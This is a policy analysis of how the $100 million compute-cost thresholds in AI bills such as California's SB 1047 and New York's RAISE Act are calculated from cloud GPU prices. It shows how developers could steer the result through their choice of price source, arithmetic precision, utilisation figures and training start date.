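# Pricing Compute for AI Regulation: Cost-Based Thresholds and How Developers Could Game Them

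## Cost-based thresholds in AI law and how the dollar figure is worked out

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) on specialised chips, and the total is the model's training compute. Legislators who want rules for only the most powerful models have tended to set the threshold in operations, because a developer can estimate the count before training begins and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The usual threshold in American bills is 10^26 operations.

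Some bills add a second, cost-based threshold, which is met only when spending on compute or AI development, or the value of either, passes a set sum, most often $100 million. Developers can count operations, but they need a price to work out a dollar figure. Large developers often own their chips, rent them from an investor or sister company, or sign long contracts at a private discount, so there may be no ordinary price to look up. Whoever chooses the price has some control over whether the law applies, and several bills left that choice to the developer.

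Tax authorities have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When one part of a corporate group sells to another, the group can set whatever price lowers its tax bill. The branch of tax law called transfer pricing regulates these internal prices, mainly by comparing them with prices that unrelated companies agree on. Its methods and long record of disputes are the closest available evidence of how a threshold based on compute prices would hold up.

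### Why a count of operations got a price tag

Much of the later wording comes from SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The final text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It would have required developers of "covered models" to write and follow a safety protocol, guard the models against theft, keep the ability to shut them down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. A new model counted as covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. For fine-tuning (training an existing covered model further on new data), the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

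A late change to SB 1047 added the dollar threshold, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The bill had covered any model above 10^26 operations, as well as any model likely to match what that much compute would have produced in 2024. The change removed the second criterion, and a model above 10^26 operations was then covered only if it also cost more than $100 million.

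The dollar threshold was meant to reassure people about the burden the bill would impose. In its analysis for the bill's June hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", first because they would reach only models built with more than $100 million of computing power. It added that startups would not face exorbitant costs. Thezvi disliked the change but agreed that nobody could now seriously argue that the bill would burden academics or small businesses.

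A threshold set only in operations cannot exclude startups for long, because compute gets cheaper. A training run that only a handful of companies can afford in one year may fit a startup's budget a few years later. A dollar threshold would still exclude the startup, even if its model turned out to be dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated this problem. From 2027 a state agency could revise the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. If the price of 10^26 operations fell below that sum, and such models proved capable of causing mass casualties, the committee expected that the legislature might have to act.

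### From operations to dollars

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, so the natural unit for pricing is the chip-hour, one chip used for one hour. Getting from operations to dollars takes one line:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) ÷ 3,600 × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. In practice, chips wait for data and for each other, so a training run achieves only a share of peak speed, called utilisation. Dividing the run's total operations by each chip's actual speed, which is peak speed times utilisation, gives chip-seconds. Dividing by 3,600 converts these to chip-hours, and multiplying by the price per chip-hour gives the cost in dollars.

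The base run is 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit precision (a format that stores each number in 16 binary digits). At an assumed 40% utilisation, each chip performs 395.6 trillion useful operations a second, so the run needs about 253 billion chip-seconds, or 70.2 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 chips would take nearly five months to complete it.

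At 70.2 million H100-hours, the base run exceeds the $100 million threshold only if each hour costs more than $1.42. The model's legal status therefore depends on the right price for an H100-hour.

The table shows that the crossing price varies considerably with the engineering. The last column uses $2 an hour only as an example.

| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Chip-hours | Price at which the run crosses $100 million | Cost at $2 an hour |
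|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (base run) | 40% | 70.2 million | $1.42 | $140 million |
| 16-bit | 30% | 93.6 million | $1.07 | $187 million |
| 8-bit | 40% | 35.1 million | $2.85 | $70 million |
| 8-bit | 30% | 46.8 million | $2.14 | $94 million |

All four rows describe 10^26 operations on the same chip at the same hourly price, yet the cost ranges from $70 million to $187 million. Disagreement over the hourly price could widen that range.

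In the 8-bit rows, the crossing price doubles because an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, which halves the hours needed at equal utilisation. SB 1047 counted "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of their precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic left a model's operation count unchanged but halved its cost under the dollar test. Developers have good engineering reasons to make the switch, so it can change the result of the dollar test even when no one is trying to game it. Real runs mix the two formats, so their crossing prices fall between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures.

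A developer with low utilisation pays for more chip hours, so a run at 30% utilisation crosses the threshold at $1.07, while a better-organised run of the same size crosses it at $1.42. If skill at running a cluster goes along with skill at building models, the test catches less skilled developers more easily than skilled ones, which is the opposite of what it should do.

SB 1047's wording left room to argue that unused chip capacity should not count towards the cost. The bill priced "a quantity of computing power", measured in operations, whereas cloud providers charge by the hour. A developer might convert operations into hours at peak speed, as if utilisation were 100%. The base run would then need only 28.1 million chip-hours and would cross the threshold at $3.56 per chip-hour. The argument is strained, since no customer can rent chips that run at full utilisation, but the bill contained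 no utilisation figure to rebut it.

A dollar figure alone is not enough to work out the assumptions behind it. According to thezvi, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark roughly estimated at the time that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chip. The $70 million could fit either the base run at $1 an hour or the 8-bit version at $2 an hour.

### What the three phrases in SB 1047 settled

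Under SB 1047, developers were to price their compute using the "average market prices of cloud compute" rather than their own accounts. This gives an imputed cost, which is the compute used multiplied by a market price, whatever the developer paid. Actual cost is what the developer paid for the compute used, or what its own hardware cost it for that compute. Under an imputed-cost test, a company cannot lower its figure by claiming that the chips in its own data centre were nearly free or by getting generous terms from a cloud partner.

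That is a strength, but the rest of the phrase is vague. Cloud compute has many prices, and the bill did not specify a chip, contract length, region or averaging method, so a developer still had to decide which price to use. On the base run, each one-cent change in the hourly price changes the calculated cost by $702,000. By contrast, the bill adjusted its $100 million threshold for inflation each year to the nearest $100.

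The next element was the date, "at the start of training". An earlier draft had attached the time to the assessment and based the test on what the developer reasonably thought "at the time of training". The amendments in the committee's June analysis attached it to the price instead. This was a sensible change because most of the duties began before training did, so a developer had to know in advance whether it was covered. It could not have known that if the price kept changing for five months. With a fixed date, price changes during a run don't affect whether a developer is covered.

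Fixing the price date at the start of training also gives developers a reason to time that start. The base run costs $101.8 million at $1.45 an hour and $98.3 million at $1.40, so a developer that expects the price to fall by five cents has a reason to begin in March instead of February. It may also be able to choose what counts as the start, because the bill did not define the start of training. Large projects usually begin with small pilot runs, and a developer can build a new model by continuing to train an old one.

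Setting a date for the calculation also doesn't fix the number of chip-hours, which is only planned when a run starts. SB 1047 defined a covered model by the compute that went into its training, so a project that planned to spend $95 million but went over the threshold would have become covered partway through, too late to meet the duties that applied before training.

The dollar figure was to be "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The word "reasonably" let California's attorney general challenge an arbitrary price in court, but more than one price can be reasonable. If any price from $1.30 to $1.60 is defensible, the base run costs between $91 million and $112 million, and a developer that picks the bottom of the range has followed the law.

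The phrase also appears in different places in the two tests. In the fine-tuning test it directly follows "the cost of which", so the developer assesses the whole cost, including the chip-hours. In the main test it comes at the end, after the price and the date, where it could apply to the whole calculation or only to the price. For a developer that is optimistic about its own utilisation, the two readings could differ by tens of millions of dollars.

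Reasonableness is also hard to enforce when nobody else sees the assessment. Developers of covered models had to hire auditors and send signed compliance statements to the attorney general, but a developer that assessed its run at $98 million was exempt from both requirements. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to keep records on customers that used enough compute to train a covered model, and to give those records to the attorney general on request. The records might have shown how much compute a run used, but they would not have established its cost, and the operator had to make the same cost calculation to know which customers to record.

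The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, by contrast, had no effect at almost any realistic price. At the base run's settings, 3 × 10^25 operations take 21.1 million chip-hours, which cost $10 million at just 47 cents an hour. At any higher price, a run that reached the operations threshold would also pass the dollar threshold, so only the operations count mattered.

A price test caused trouble in another part of SB 1047, the definition of "covered model derivatives". This second category included lightly fine-tuned copies of a covered model. In the June version, a copy belonged there if its fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That clause worked without a price test, but the final version added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $50,000 to strip out its safeguards was too cheap to be either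 a new covered model or a derivative of the old one, unless another entry in the definition covered it. The drafters cannot have intended to exclude such a copy.

### New York: a cost incurred, or a cost calculated?

New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) reused California's wording and put a new phrase in front of it. The 2025 Assembly bill, A6453, defined "compute cost" as the "cost incurred to pay for" a model's training compute, "calculated using" California's formula, which was the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices on the date training began. New York also limited the calculation to American prices.

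The two halves conflict because lawyers and accountants would ordinarily call a "cost incurred to pay for" something an actual cost, while a cost "calculated using" market prices is an imputed one. Suppose a developer performs the base run on chips it owns, at an actual cost of $1.20 per chip-hour, while the market average is $2. Its compute cost is $84 million on the first reading, so the law does not apply, but $140 million on the second, so the law does apply.

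The imputed reading is better. If the developer's own costs determined the figure, the reference to market prices would serve almost no purpose, and neither would the date, since bills for a long training run arrive over months. SB 1047 had reached the same result without the awkward opening words.

Still, a court is supposed to give every word some effect, including "incurred to pay". The phrase may determine which compute counts, with market prices then setting its value. A developer would count compute it paid for at the market rate and leave out compute it received free. It would be unclear whether buying chips outright counts as paying for compute. This middle reading would greatly benefit a company with a large allotment of donated cloud time.

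Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, she and the legislature had agreed to amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the price test with one based on revenue. The text Hochul signed, S6953-B (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), is still the most developed version of the price test that any state has reached.

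It kept "incurred to pay" and "calculated using", so the central ambiguity remained. But it limited compute cost to compute "used in the final training run" and required the prices to be "published" ones.

Using published prices helps outsiders check the figure. It probably also raises the figure, because the prices companies keep private tend to be discounted and are left out of the average.

By contrast, the phrase "final training run" can lower the counted cost. Suppose a developer spends 10 million chip-hours on a false start and then completes the base run. At $1.35 an hour, the two together cost $108 million, while the final run alone costs $95 million. Legislators might reasonably want to leave out failed experiments, which add nothing to the finished model. But modern models go through several stages of training, usually a long general stage followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement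 learning (training by reward), and a developer could try to argue that only the last stage is the final run. The amending bill, which counts only operations, expressly includes those later stages.

The signed text also had a test based on cost alone. If a developer made a smaller model by knowledge distillation, which means training it on a frontier model or that model's outputs, the smaller model was covered once its compute cost passed $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. For a given training run, coverage therefore depended only on the price the developer chose. At $2 an hour and the base run's settings, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

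The penalties changed the most between the two versions. A6453 required a developer to send the attorney general its updated total compute cost each year. It capped fines at 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones, and specified that the total was the one "reported by the large developer". Both a developer's coverage under the bill and its maximum fines therefore depended on its own assessment of its compute cost. A developer whose only frontier model was the base run, valued at $2 an hour, would have faced a fine of at most $7 million for a first violation and $21 million for later ones. If it had found a defensible price of $1.50, its reported total would have fallen to $105 million and its maximum fines to about $5.3 million and $15.8 million.

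SB 1047 also based its fines on the cost of compute, at 10% and 30%, but its penalty clause used average market prices "at the time of training" and left out the words about the developer's assessment, so a court could calculate the cost itself. thezvi welcomed an early version of this clause as a guard against "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's habit of arranging its books so that successful films show no profit.

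The signed RAISE text removed the link between fines and compute cost. It capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These caps equal what A6453's percentages would give for a developer that reports exactly $200 million in compute costs. Developers with higher compute costs faced lower maximum fines under the fixed caps, and for the largest companies the difference was large. The change also meant that a developer could no longer reduce a fine by understating the price of its compute.

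The duty to report compute cost was also removed, which is harder to defend. The signed text prohibited knowingly false statements only by large developers and only in documents that the act required. A company that privately valued its first big run at $98 million was not a large developer and did not have to produce any of these documents, so the attorney general would have had to suspect the problem before being able to look for it.

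### "And", "or", and prices that move

SB 1047 and the main RAISE test covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Suppose $100 million buys N operations at current prices. Requiring both conditions covers only models above the larger of 10^26 and N, whereas requiring either one would cover all models above the smaller.

For the base run's chips and settings, N is 7.1 × 10^25 at $2 an hour. Every model over the operations line is then also over the dollar line, so the dollar line has no effect. At $1 an hour, N is 1.42 × 10^26, and only the dollar line matters. In 2024, thezvi thought this second situation was about to arrive: "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead. Long live the $100 million." By the arithmetic above, he would be right whenever a chip-hour costs less than $1.42, or less than $2.85 for a developer that trains in 8-bit.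 Above those prices, the operations line still determines which models are covered.

When a law joins its compute and cost thresholds with "and", a developer can escape by falling below either one, so it will choose the one that is easier to manipulate. A developer with indisputable logs of 1.1 × 10^26 operations may still avoid the law if a favourable price keeps its calculated cost below the threshold. If the thresholds were joined with "or", the law would cover that developer whatever price it used.

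Because a model also had to meet the cost threshold, the Californian agency's power to lower the operations threshold would have had less effect. Suppose the agency had decided in 2028 that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous, and had lowered the threshold to that level. At the base run's settings, training such a model takes 7 million chip-hours, so it would reach $100 million only if each chip-hour cost $14.24. At ordinary prices, the change would have covered no additional models.

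Prices also move, and the bills handled this poorly. SB 1047 raised its dollar figures each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, which follows things like rent and groceries. RAISE had no adjustment at all. Neither method follows the price of compute. If that price falls by a steady fraction each year, the number of operations that the threshold sum will buy grows like this:

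operations after t years = operations now × ((1 + inflation) ÷ (1 − yearly fall in price per operation))^t

This illustration assumes that $100 million initially buys exactly 10^26 operations, that inflation is 3% a year, and that the price of an operation falls 20% a year. After three years, a threshold indexed to consumer prices would be $109 million, which would buy 2.1 × 10^26 operations. After five years, it would be $116 million, which would buy 3.5 × 10^26. Without indexing, the threshold would still buy 3.1 × 10^26 operations after five years, so most of the increase comes from cheaper compute.

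If the price of an operation instead rises by 20% a year, the indexed sum buys only 6.3 × 10^25 operations after three years. Under an "and" test, coverage would barely change, because models would still have to meet the 10^26-operation threshold. Under an "or" test, the law would cover smaller and smaller models, for reasons unrelated to what they can do.

The relevant price is the price per operation. If a new chip rents for twice as much per hour but works three times as fast, a run costs a third less, even if every hourly price on the market has gone up.

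Manipulated hourly prices are not much of a worry for the largest developers. A run of 10^27 operations takes 702 million chip-hours at the base run's settings, so it would cost less than $100 million only at 14 cents an hour or less. No honest averaging produces a price that low, and a dishonest average seems unlikely to survive a lawsuit. thezvi made much the same point in 2024, expecting the biggest models soon to use far more compute than $100 million could buy. The hourly price does decide which side of the threshold a developer falls on when its costs are within a factor of two or three of $100 million. This group includes the second tier, newcomers, and companies that build on someone else's model.

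Some drafts use a cost threshold alone, rather than combining it with a threshold for the number of operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, House Bill 3506, would cover a developer that has trained a model with compute costing at least $100 million when priced at "prevailing market prices of cloud computing". The bill doesn't specify the date for those prices or who should assess the cost.

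### When developers want to be above the line

Developers near the cost threshold have so far wanted their compute to look cheap, because crossing it has meant duties and fines. If crossing it brought a benefit, they would want their compute to look expensive.

Senate Bill 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, offered developers of frontier models protection from lawsuits over "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer was protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill defined a frontier model as one that either was trained with more than 10^26 operations or "has a compute cost that exceeds $100,000,000", but it did not define compute cost.

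This drafting is very generous to a developer seeking protection. The "or" means a model qualifies by meeting whichever threshold is easier. Because the text doesn't define cost, the developer can look for the reading that gives the highest figure, counting list prices, every abandoned run, and perhaps the purchase of the chips. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations falls well short of the compute threshold. Training it on H100s at $2 an hour each would cost $84 million at 40% utilisation, which is too little to qualify. At 30% utilisation it would cost $112 million and qualify, so a developer could gain protection by running its cluster inefficiently.

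Under Illinois's SB 3444, a safeguard against understating a model's cost is useless and may do harm. For instance, a rule that takes the lowest reasonable price would be a sound precaution under that bill but a loophole under California's SB 1047. The bills also differ in who would be likely to challenge the developer's figure. Under SB 1047 it was the attorney general, perhaps before anything had gone wrong, while under SB 3444 it would have been the victims of a disaster, trying to prove in court that the model had cost less than the developer claimed.

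The bill stalled in the Senate. In April, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that OpenAI supported it, Anthropic opposed it, and legal experts thought it unlikely to pass. One of them, the law professor Gabriel Weil, called its approach "pretty indefensible". By mid-May OpenAI had backed away. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer had told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability provision. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it there in July. Governor JB Pritzker had by then signed a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty,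 2026) reported on 6 July.

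## What counts as the market price of cloud compute

SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act relied on an average market price for cloud compute without specifying which prices to include. In 2026, an hour on an H100 cost from about $1 to more than $11, depending on the seller, the length of the commitment and the services included.

### Five kinds of price

The easiest price to find is the on-demand list price, which a cloud company posts for customers who rent by the hour without a commitment. The highest list prices come from hyperscalers, the giant general-purpose clouds such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In April 2026 Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* showed Amazon Web Services (AWS) charging $55.04 an hour for a server with eight H100s, or $6.88 per chip. Google charged about $11.06 per chip in July, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). *Cheapest H100 rental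 per hour*, from gpu-cost.pages.dev, points out that hyperscalers rent H100s only as whole servers, with plenty of ordinary processors, memory and support included, so part of the premium pays for those extras.

A cloud provider can list a price for servers that aren't available to rent. One AWS customer quoted by InfoQ (2026) complained that the company's AI servers were rarely available on demand, so the advertised price was not the one people paid. The base run needs 20,000 chips for nearly five months, which nobody can rent on demand.

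Customers who book ahead pay a reserved price. AWS sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks, which include fast networking between the chips. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists an H100 at $5.19 an hour in Atlanta, while IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives $5.97 for Virginia, Ohio and Oregon. These blocks are too small and too short for a frontier run. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* says they are for "short duration" work, and a customer quoted by AWS mentions getting up to 512 H100s. AWS may have raised that limit since, but the base run would take more than 15 years on 512 chips.

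Frontier developers mostly sign long contracts instead. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the chip rental market, says AI labs dominate contracts of four to five years, with single clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The two sides negotiate the price privately. The labs often rent bare machines and run their own software on them, so the price may cover less than a hyperscaler's list price does. Long contracts are the only reliable way to get enough compute for a frontier run, but their prices are the hardest in this market to look up.

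Spot prices apply to spare capacity that the owner can take back at short notice. CostBench's *All CoreWeave Plans & Pricing* lists a spot price of $19.71 an hour for eight H100s, or $2.46 each, at CoreWeave, the best-known of the neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips). CloudZero reports an on-demand price of $6.16. CoreWeave offers both as "burst" capacity for customers who don't want a long commitment. Spot chips are poorly suited to big training runs because losing one machine usually forces the whole job to restart from its last saved copy. They also aren't always cheap. SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay AWS $14 an hour for spot access to Nvidia's B200 in early 2026.

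The lowest prices come from small providers. In June 2026 gpu-cost.pages.dev listed a slower version of the H100 at $1.90 an hour on Hyperstack, and an H100 at about $0.95 on Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their machines. Such sellers include very little besides the chip, and they could not have hosted the base run. Earlier that year, according to SemiAnalysis, even 64 H100s in one place were hard to find.

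A rental index combines many of these prices into one published figure. That figure is not an offer to rent chips, and it includes the price of whatever services its sources included in theirs.

Even a precise price per chip-hour omits part of the cost of training. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) also includes storage, outside networking, management software, support, and the hours lost to failures and setup in the full cost of a cluster. AWS, for instance, charges 3% to 10% of the whole bill for support. A statute that prices "cloud compute" could include or exclude these items, and in a close case that choice would decide whether a model is covered.

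### The base run at 2026 prices

The table shows what the base run would cost at each price, both for its 70.2 million chip-hours and for the 35.1 million it would need in 8-bit arithmetic. It also includes two index figures and a survey of one-year contracts. The survey's range covers the middle half of the prices.

| H100 price | Per chip-hour | Base run | Same run in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on-demand list (July) | $11.06 | $776 million | $388 million |
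| AWS, on-demand list (April) | $6.88 | $483 million | $241 million |
| CoreWeave, on-demand list | $6.16 | $432 million | $216 million |
| AWS, Capacity Block (October) | $5.97 | $419 million | $210 million |
| AWS, one-year commitment (April) | $4.33 | $304 million | $152 million |
| SemiAnalysis composite index | $2.82 | $198 million | $99 million |
| Silicon Data index (late May) | $2.64 | $185 million | $93 million |
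| CoreWeave, spot | $2.46 | $173 million | $86 million |
| One-year contracts (April) | $2.10–2.70 | $147–190 million | $74–95 million |
| Hyperstack, on demand (June) | $1.90 | $133 million | $67 million |
| Vast.ai, marketplace (June) | $0.95 | $67 million | $33 million |

At 2026 prices, the base run costs over $100 million in every row except Vast.ai's. The cheapest listings IntuitionLabs found in July, at $1.38 to $1.49, fall on either side of the $1.42 crossing price, but no sensible average would be that low. A developer would have had more room in October 2025, when the lower end of SemiAnalysis' range for one-year contracts was $1.45. At that price, the run costs just under $102 million.

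The 8-bit run, by contrast, costs well above the threshold at the posted and committed prices of AWS, Google and CoreWeave, but below it at the prices from indices, private contracts, the spot market and small providers. At SemiAnalysis' composite price, the run costs about $1 million below the threshold. A developer training mostly in 8-bit could therefore choose its legal status by choosing its price source, and could defend either choice as a market price.

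### What "average" leaves open

Suppose three hyperscalers charge $6.88 an hour and 72 smaller companies charge $2.64. If each provider counts once, the mean price is $2.81 and the 8-bit run costs just under $99 million. At the median price of $2.64, the run costs $93 million.

Weighting by volume changes the result substantially. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), which AWS commissioned, cites an estimate that the three largest providers hold about 75% of the public cloud market. If these hyperscalers get 75% of the weight, the same prices average $5.82 and the run costs $204 million. A volume-weighted average better reflects what buyers pay, but only if it uses the prices at which the volume sold. Giving more weight to a hyperscaler's list price makes the average less accurate when its big customers don't pay that price.

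The market price also depends on the choice of chip. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers and reports a November 2026 median of $1.60 an hour for a group that includes the H100, the H200 and the older A100. Multiplying $1.60 by H100 hours would price the base run at $112 million. That calculation is wrong because the median includes rents for the slower A100, while the hours assume an H100's speed, but a statute that never mentions chips doesn't clearly forbid it. The listings behind Sarı's medians also change every month, so a median can move even if no provider changes its price.

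One company's prices can differ widely by region. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reports that AWS charged $49.75 an hour for an eight-chip H200 server in Northern California, 25% more than the $39.80 it charged in most other regions. New York's restriction to American prices would not have settled which of the two to use.

It is harder to decide which contract length to use, because a five-month training run may use chips rented on a five-year contract. The five-month rental price would match the length of the run, while the five-year price would match how the developer buys compute. As an example of how much a commitment can lower the price, Holori lists a one-year AWS plan at 37% below the on-demand price for the same server.

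SB 1047 used prices "at the start of training", which could mean that day's price or an average over the surrounding month or quarter. In spring 2026, the choice would have decided whether a run of 10^26 operations on B200s, Nvidia's generation after the H100, crossed the cost threshold. Tunguz, an investor who writes about the market, reported that one index of B200 rents rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. A B200 can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the run would take about 30.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Its cost would have risen from $71 million to $153 million.

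List prices also jump, but less often. AWS raised its Capacity Block prices by about 15% in January and by roughly another 20% on 1 July, according to *AWS Capacity Blocks Pricing 2026*, a blog post from Spheron, an AWS competitor. Large customers usually negotiate a percentage off the list price, so a 15% rise in the list price raises their costs by 15% too, as InfoQ explains.

### How the indices are built

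With an index, the publisher makes most of these choices for developers, but publishers disagree about them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted mean of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces that gives hyperscalers more weight. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for this type of chip.) SemiAnalysis prefers sources whose prices move with the market to static price lists, which probably explains why the index is so far below the hyperscalers' list prices. For the H100, the index also includes contract prices from a survey.

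Silicon Data (2025) built its daily H100 index from 3.5 million rental platform price points at launch, adjusted for differences between server configurations. The data company Ornn bases its index on completed transactions instead of advertised prices. Ornn and its partner, the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), call it the first index built exclusively from completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*).

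Transaction prices can be volatile, though they seem like the better evidence. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a comparison on the personal website chris-gpu-rental.pages.dev, describes a chart from late May 2026 in which Ornn's H100 index rose sharply to about $3.20 and fell back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's index rose gradually to $2.64. The 8-bit run cost $112 million at Ornn's peak price and $92 million at its price at the end of the chart. At Silicon Data's prices, the run stayed under the threshold throughout.

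SemiAnalysis' own series diverge more slowly. Between October 2025 and March 2026, its composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while its price for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35. Providers tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for months, so an index that relies on posted prices can fail to reflect a shortage that is already raising contract prices.

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft from a company that publishes financial benchmarks, has the most detailed public rules for calculating a market price. Every hour, it would take the mean of on-demand quotes from a named panel of 15 providers that excludes hyperscalers. Each quote would count equally, so a provider with more listings would have more influence, up to a cap of 25%. The index would exclude a provider whose average price changes by more than 33% from its last accepted figure or differs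 from the panel's median by more than 60%.

These filters are designed to catch errors, and a provider could get past them by lowering its prices gradually. Suppose the index stands at $3.00 and a provider with the full 25% weight charges the same. It could cut its quotes in three hourly steps to 60% below the median without being dropped. The index would fall by 15% to $2.55, reducing the cost of the 8-bit run from $105 million to under $90 million. The provider would lose money only on chips it rented out at the low price, so it would lose none if it were sold out. A median of the 15 providers' prices would barely move. If a law uses the price on a single day, a few hours of low quotes might be enough.

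### Whether compute futures trade

A futures contract on an index pays out according to the index's value on a later date. If compute futures traded on a regulated exchange, legislators could use an index that a financial regulator had already checked for manipulation. CME Group, which runs the largest US derivatives exchanges, planned to launch two such contracts on 5 October 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set each contract's size at 730 chip-hours, about a month's use of one chip. The contracts would track Silicon Data's indices of on-demand prices at neoclouds, which exclude the hyperscalers.

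The launch date passed without approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Campbell had reported in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval would not come in time. In late October, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). In mid-November, CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* still described the contracts as pending review.

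Some related trading takes place, but it doesn't give legislators what an approved CME contract would. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports Duffy's complaint in August that Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, already offered a similar product. FalconX, a trading firm, has announced a private swap based on Ornn's H100 index.

SB 1047 and RAISE assumed that compute had a market price, but the CFTC, the responsible financial regulator, was still not sure in 2026 that one existed. Its reasons for caution apply equally to AI law. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the agency gave its preliminary view that prices form mainly in "opaque bilateral transactions" and that compute may not yet be standardised enough to support futures. It asked whether a provider could manipulate an index by adjusting its posted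 rates or moving capacity on or off a trading venue, and whether any existing price series is reliable, public and timely enough to settle a contract. By late October it had received more than 100 responses, according to Srinivasan (2026) in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*.

A successful futures market would also give traders, and not only developers near the threshold, a reason to manipulate the index. Better surveillance might more than offset the added risk.

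### A chip nobody rents

Some of the newest chips have no posted price. CoreWeave, for example, lists the GB300 without a price and asks customers to contact its sales staff. A chip that a developer designs for its own data centres may have no rental market.

Suppose such a chip has twice the H100's peak speed, so that 10^26 operations take 35.1 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. A developer that used the H100's price of $2.64 an hour would report a cost of $93 million. But a chip that is twice as fast should rent for about twice as much, which would bring the cost to $185 million, the same as on H100s.

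SB 1047's wording favours the second answer. It priced "a quantity of computing power", measured in operations, so the natural reading is the market price of 10^26 operations on any chip. But the price per operation varies by chip. The same 10^26 operations cost $185 million on H100s at Silicon Data's May price and $153 million on B200s at their April peak, or $71 million at the B200's price in early March. Pricing by the operation solves the problem of the missing chip price, but someone still has to choose a reference chip.

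### A market that trades in private

Private contracts are a more serious problem because they make up most of the market by value. CoreWeave disclosed in April 2026 that Meta had agreed to pay it about $21 billion for capacity through December 2032, which CloudZero calculates is roughly $260 million a month. An outsider can't work out the price per chip-hour without knowing how many chip-hours the contract covers.

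New York's average would have used only published prices, so it would have left out contracts like this one and covered only the smaller part of the market.

California's wording had no such restriction, so a developer could have argued that private deals belong in the average. It could then have presented the cheapest of its own contracts and rejected quotes as the market price, and the attorney general would have had little evidence to dispute it.

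Surveys can fill part of the gap. SemiAnalysis polls more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual transactions. But outsiders can't inspect the individual answers, and the firm also helps AI labs find chips and arranges some deals. Its numbers may be accurate, but a court would have to take them largely on trust.

### What happened when Medicare used a list price

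Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, has tried a benchmark of this kind. From 1998 to 2003 it paid doctors up to 95% of the "average wholesale price" for many of the drugs they gave to patients. No law defined the term. Private publishers printed the prices, which came largely from the manufacturers, and few buyers paid that much. In 2001 Congress's auditors found that doctors could buy most of the physician-administered drugs they studied for 13% to 34% below the average wholesale price. CoreWeave's discount for reserved chips is larger, at up to 60% according to CloudZero.

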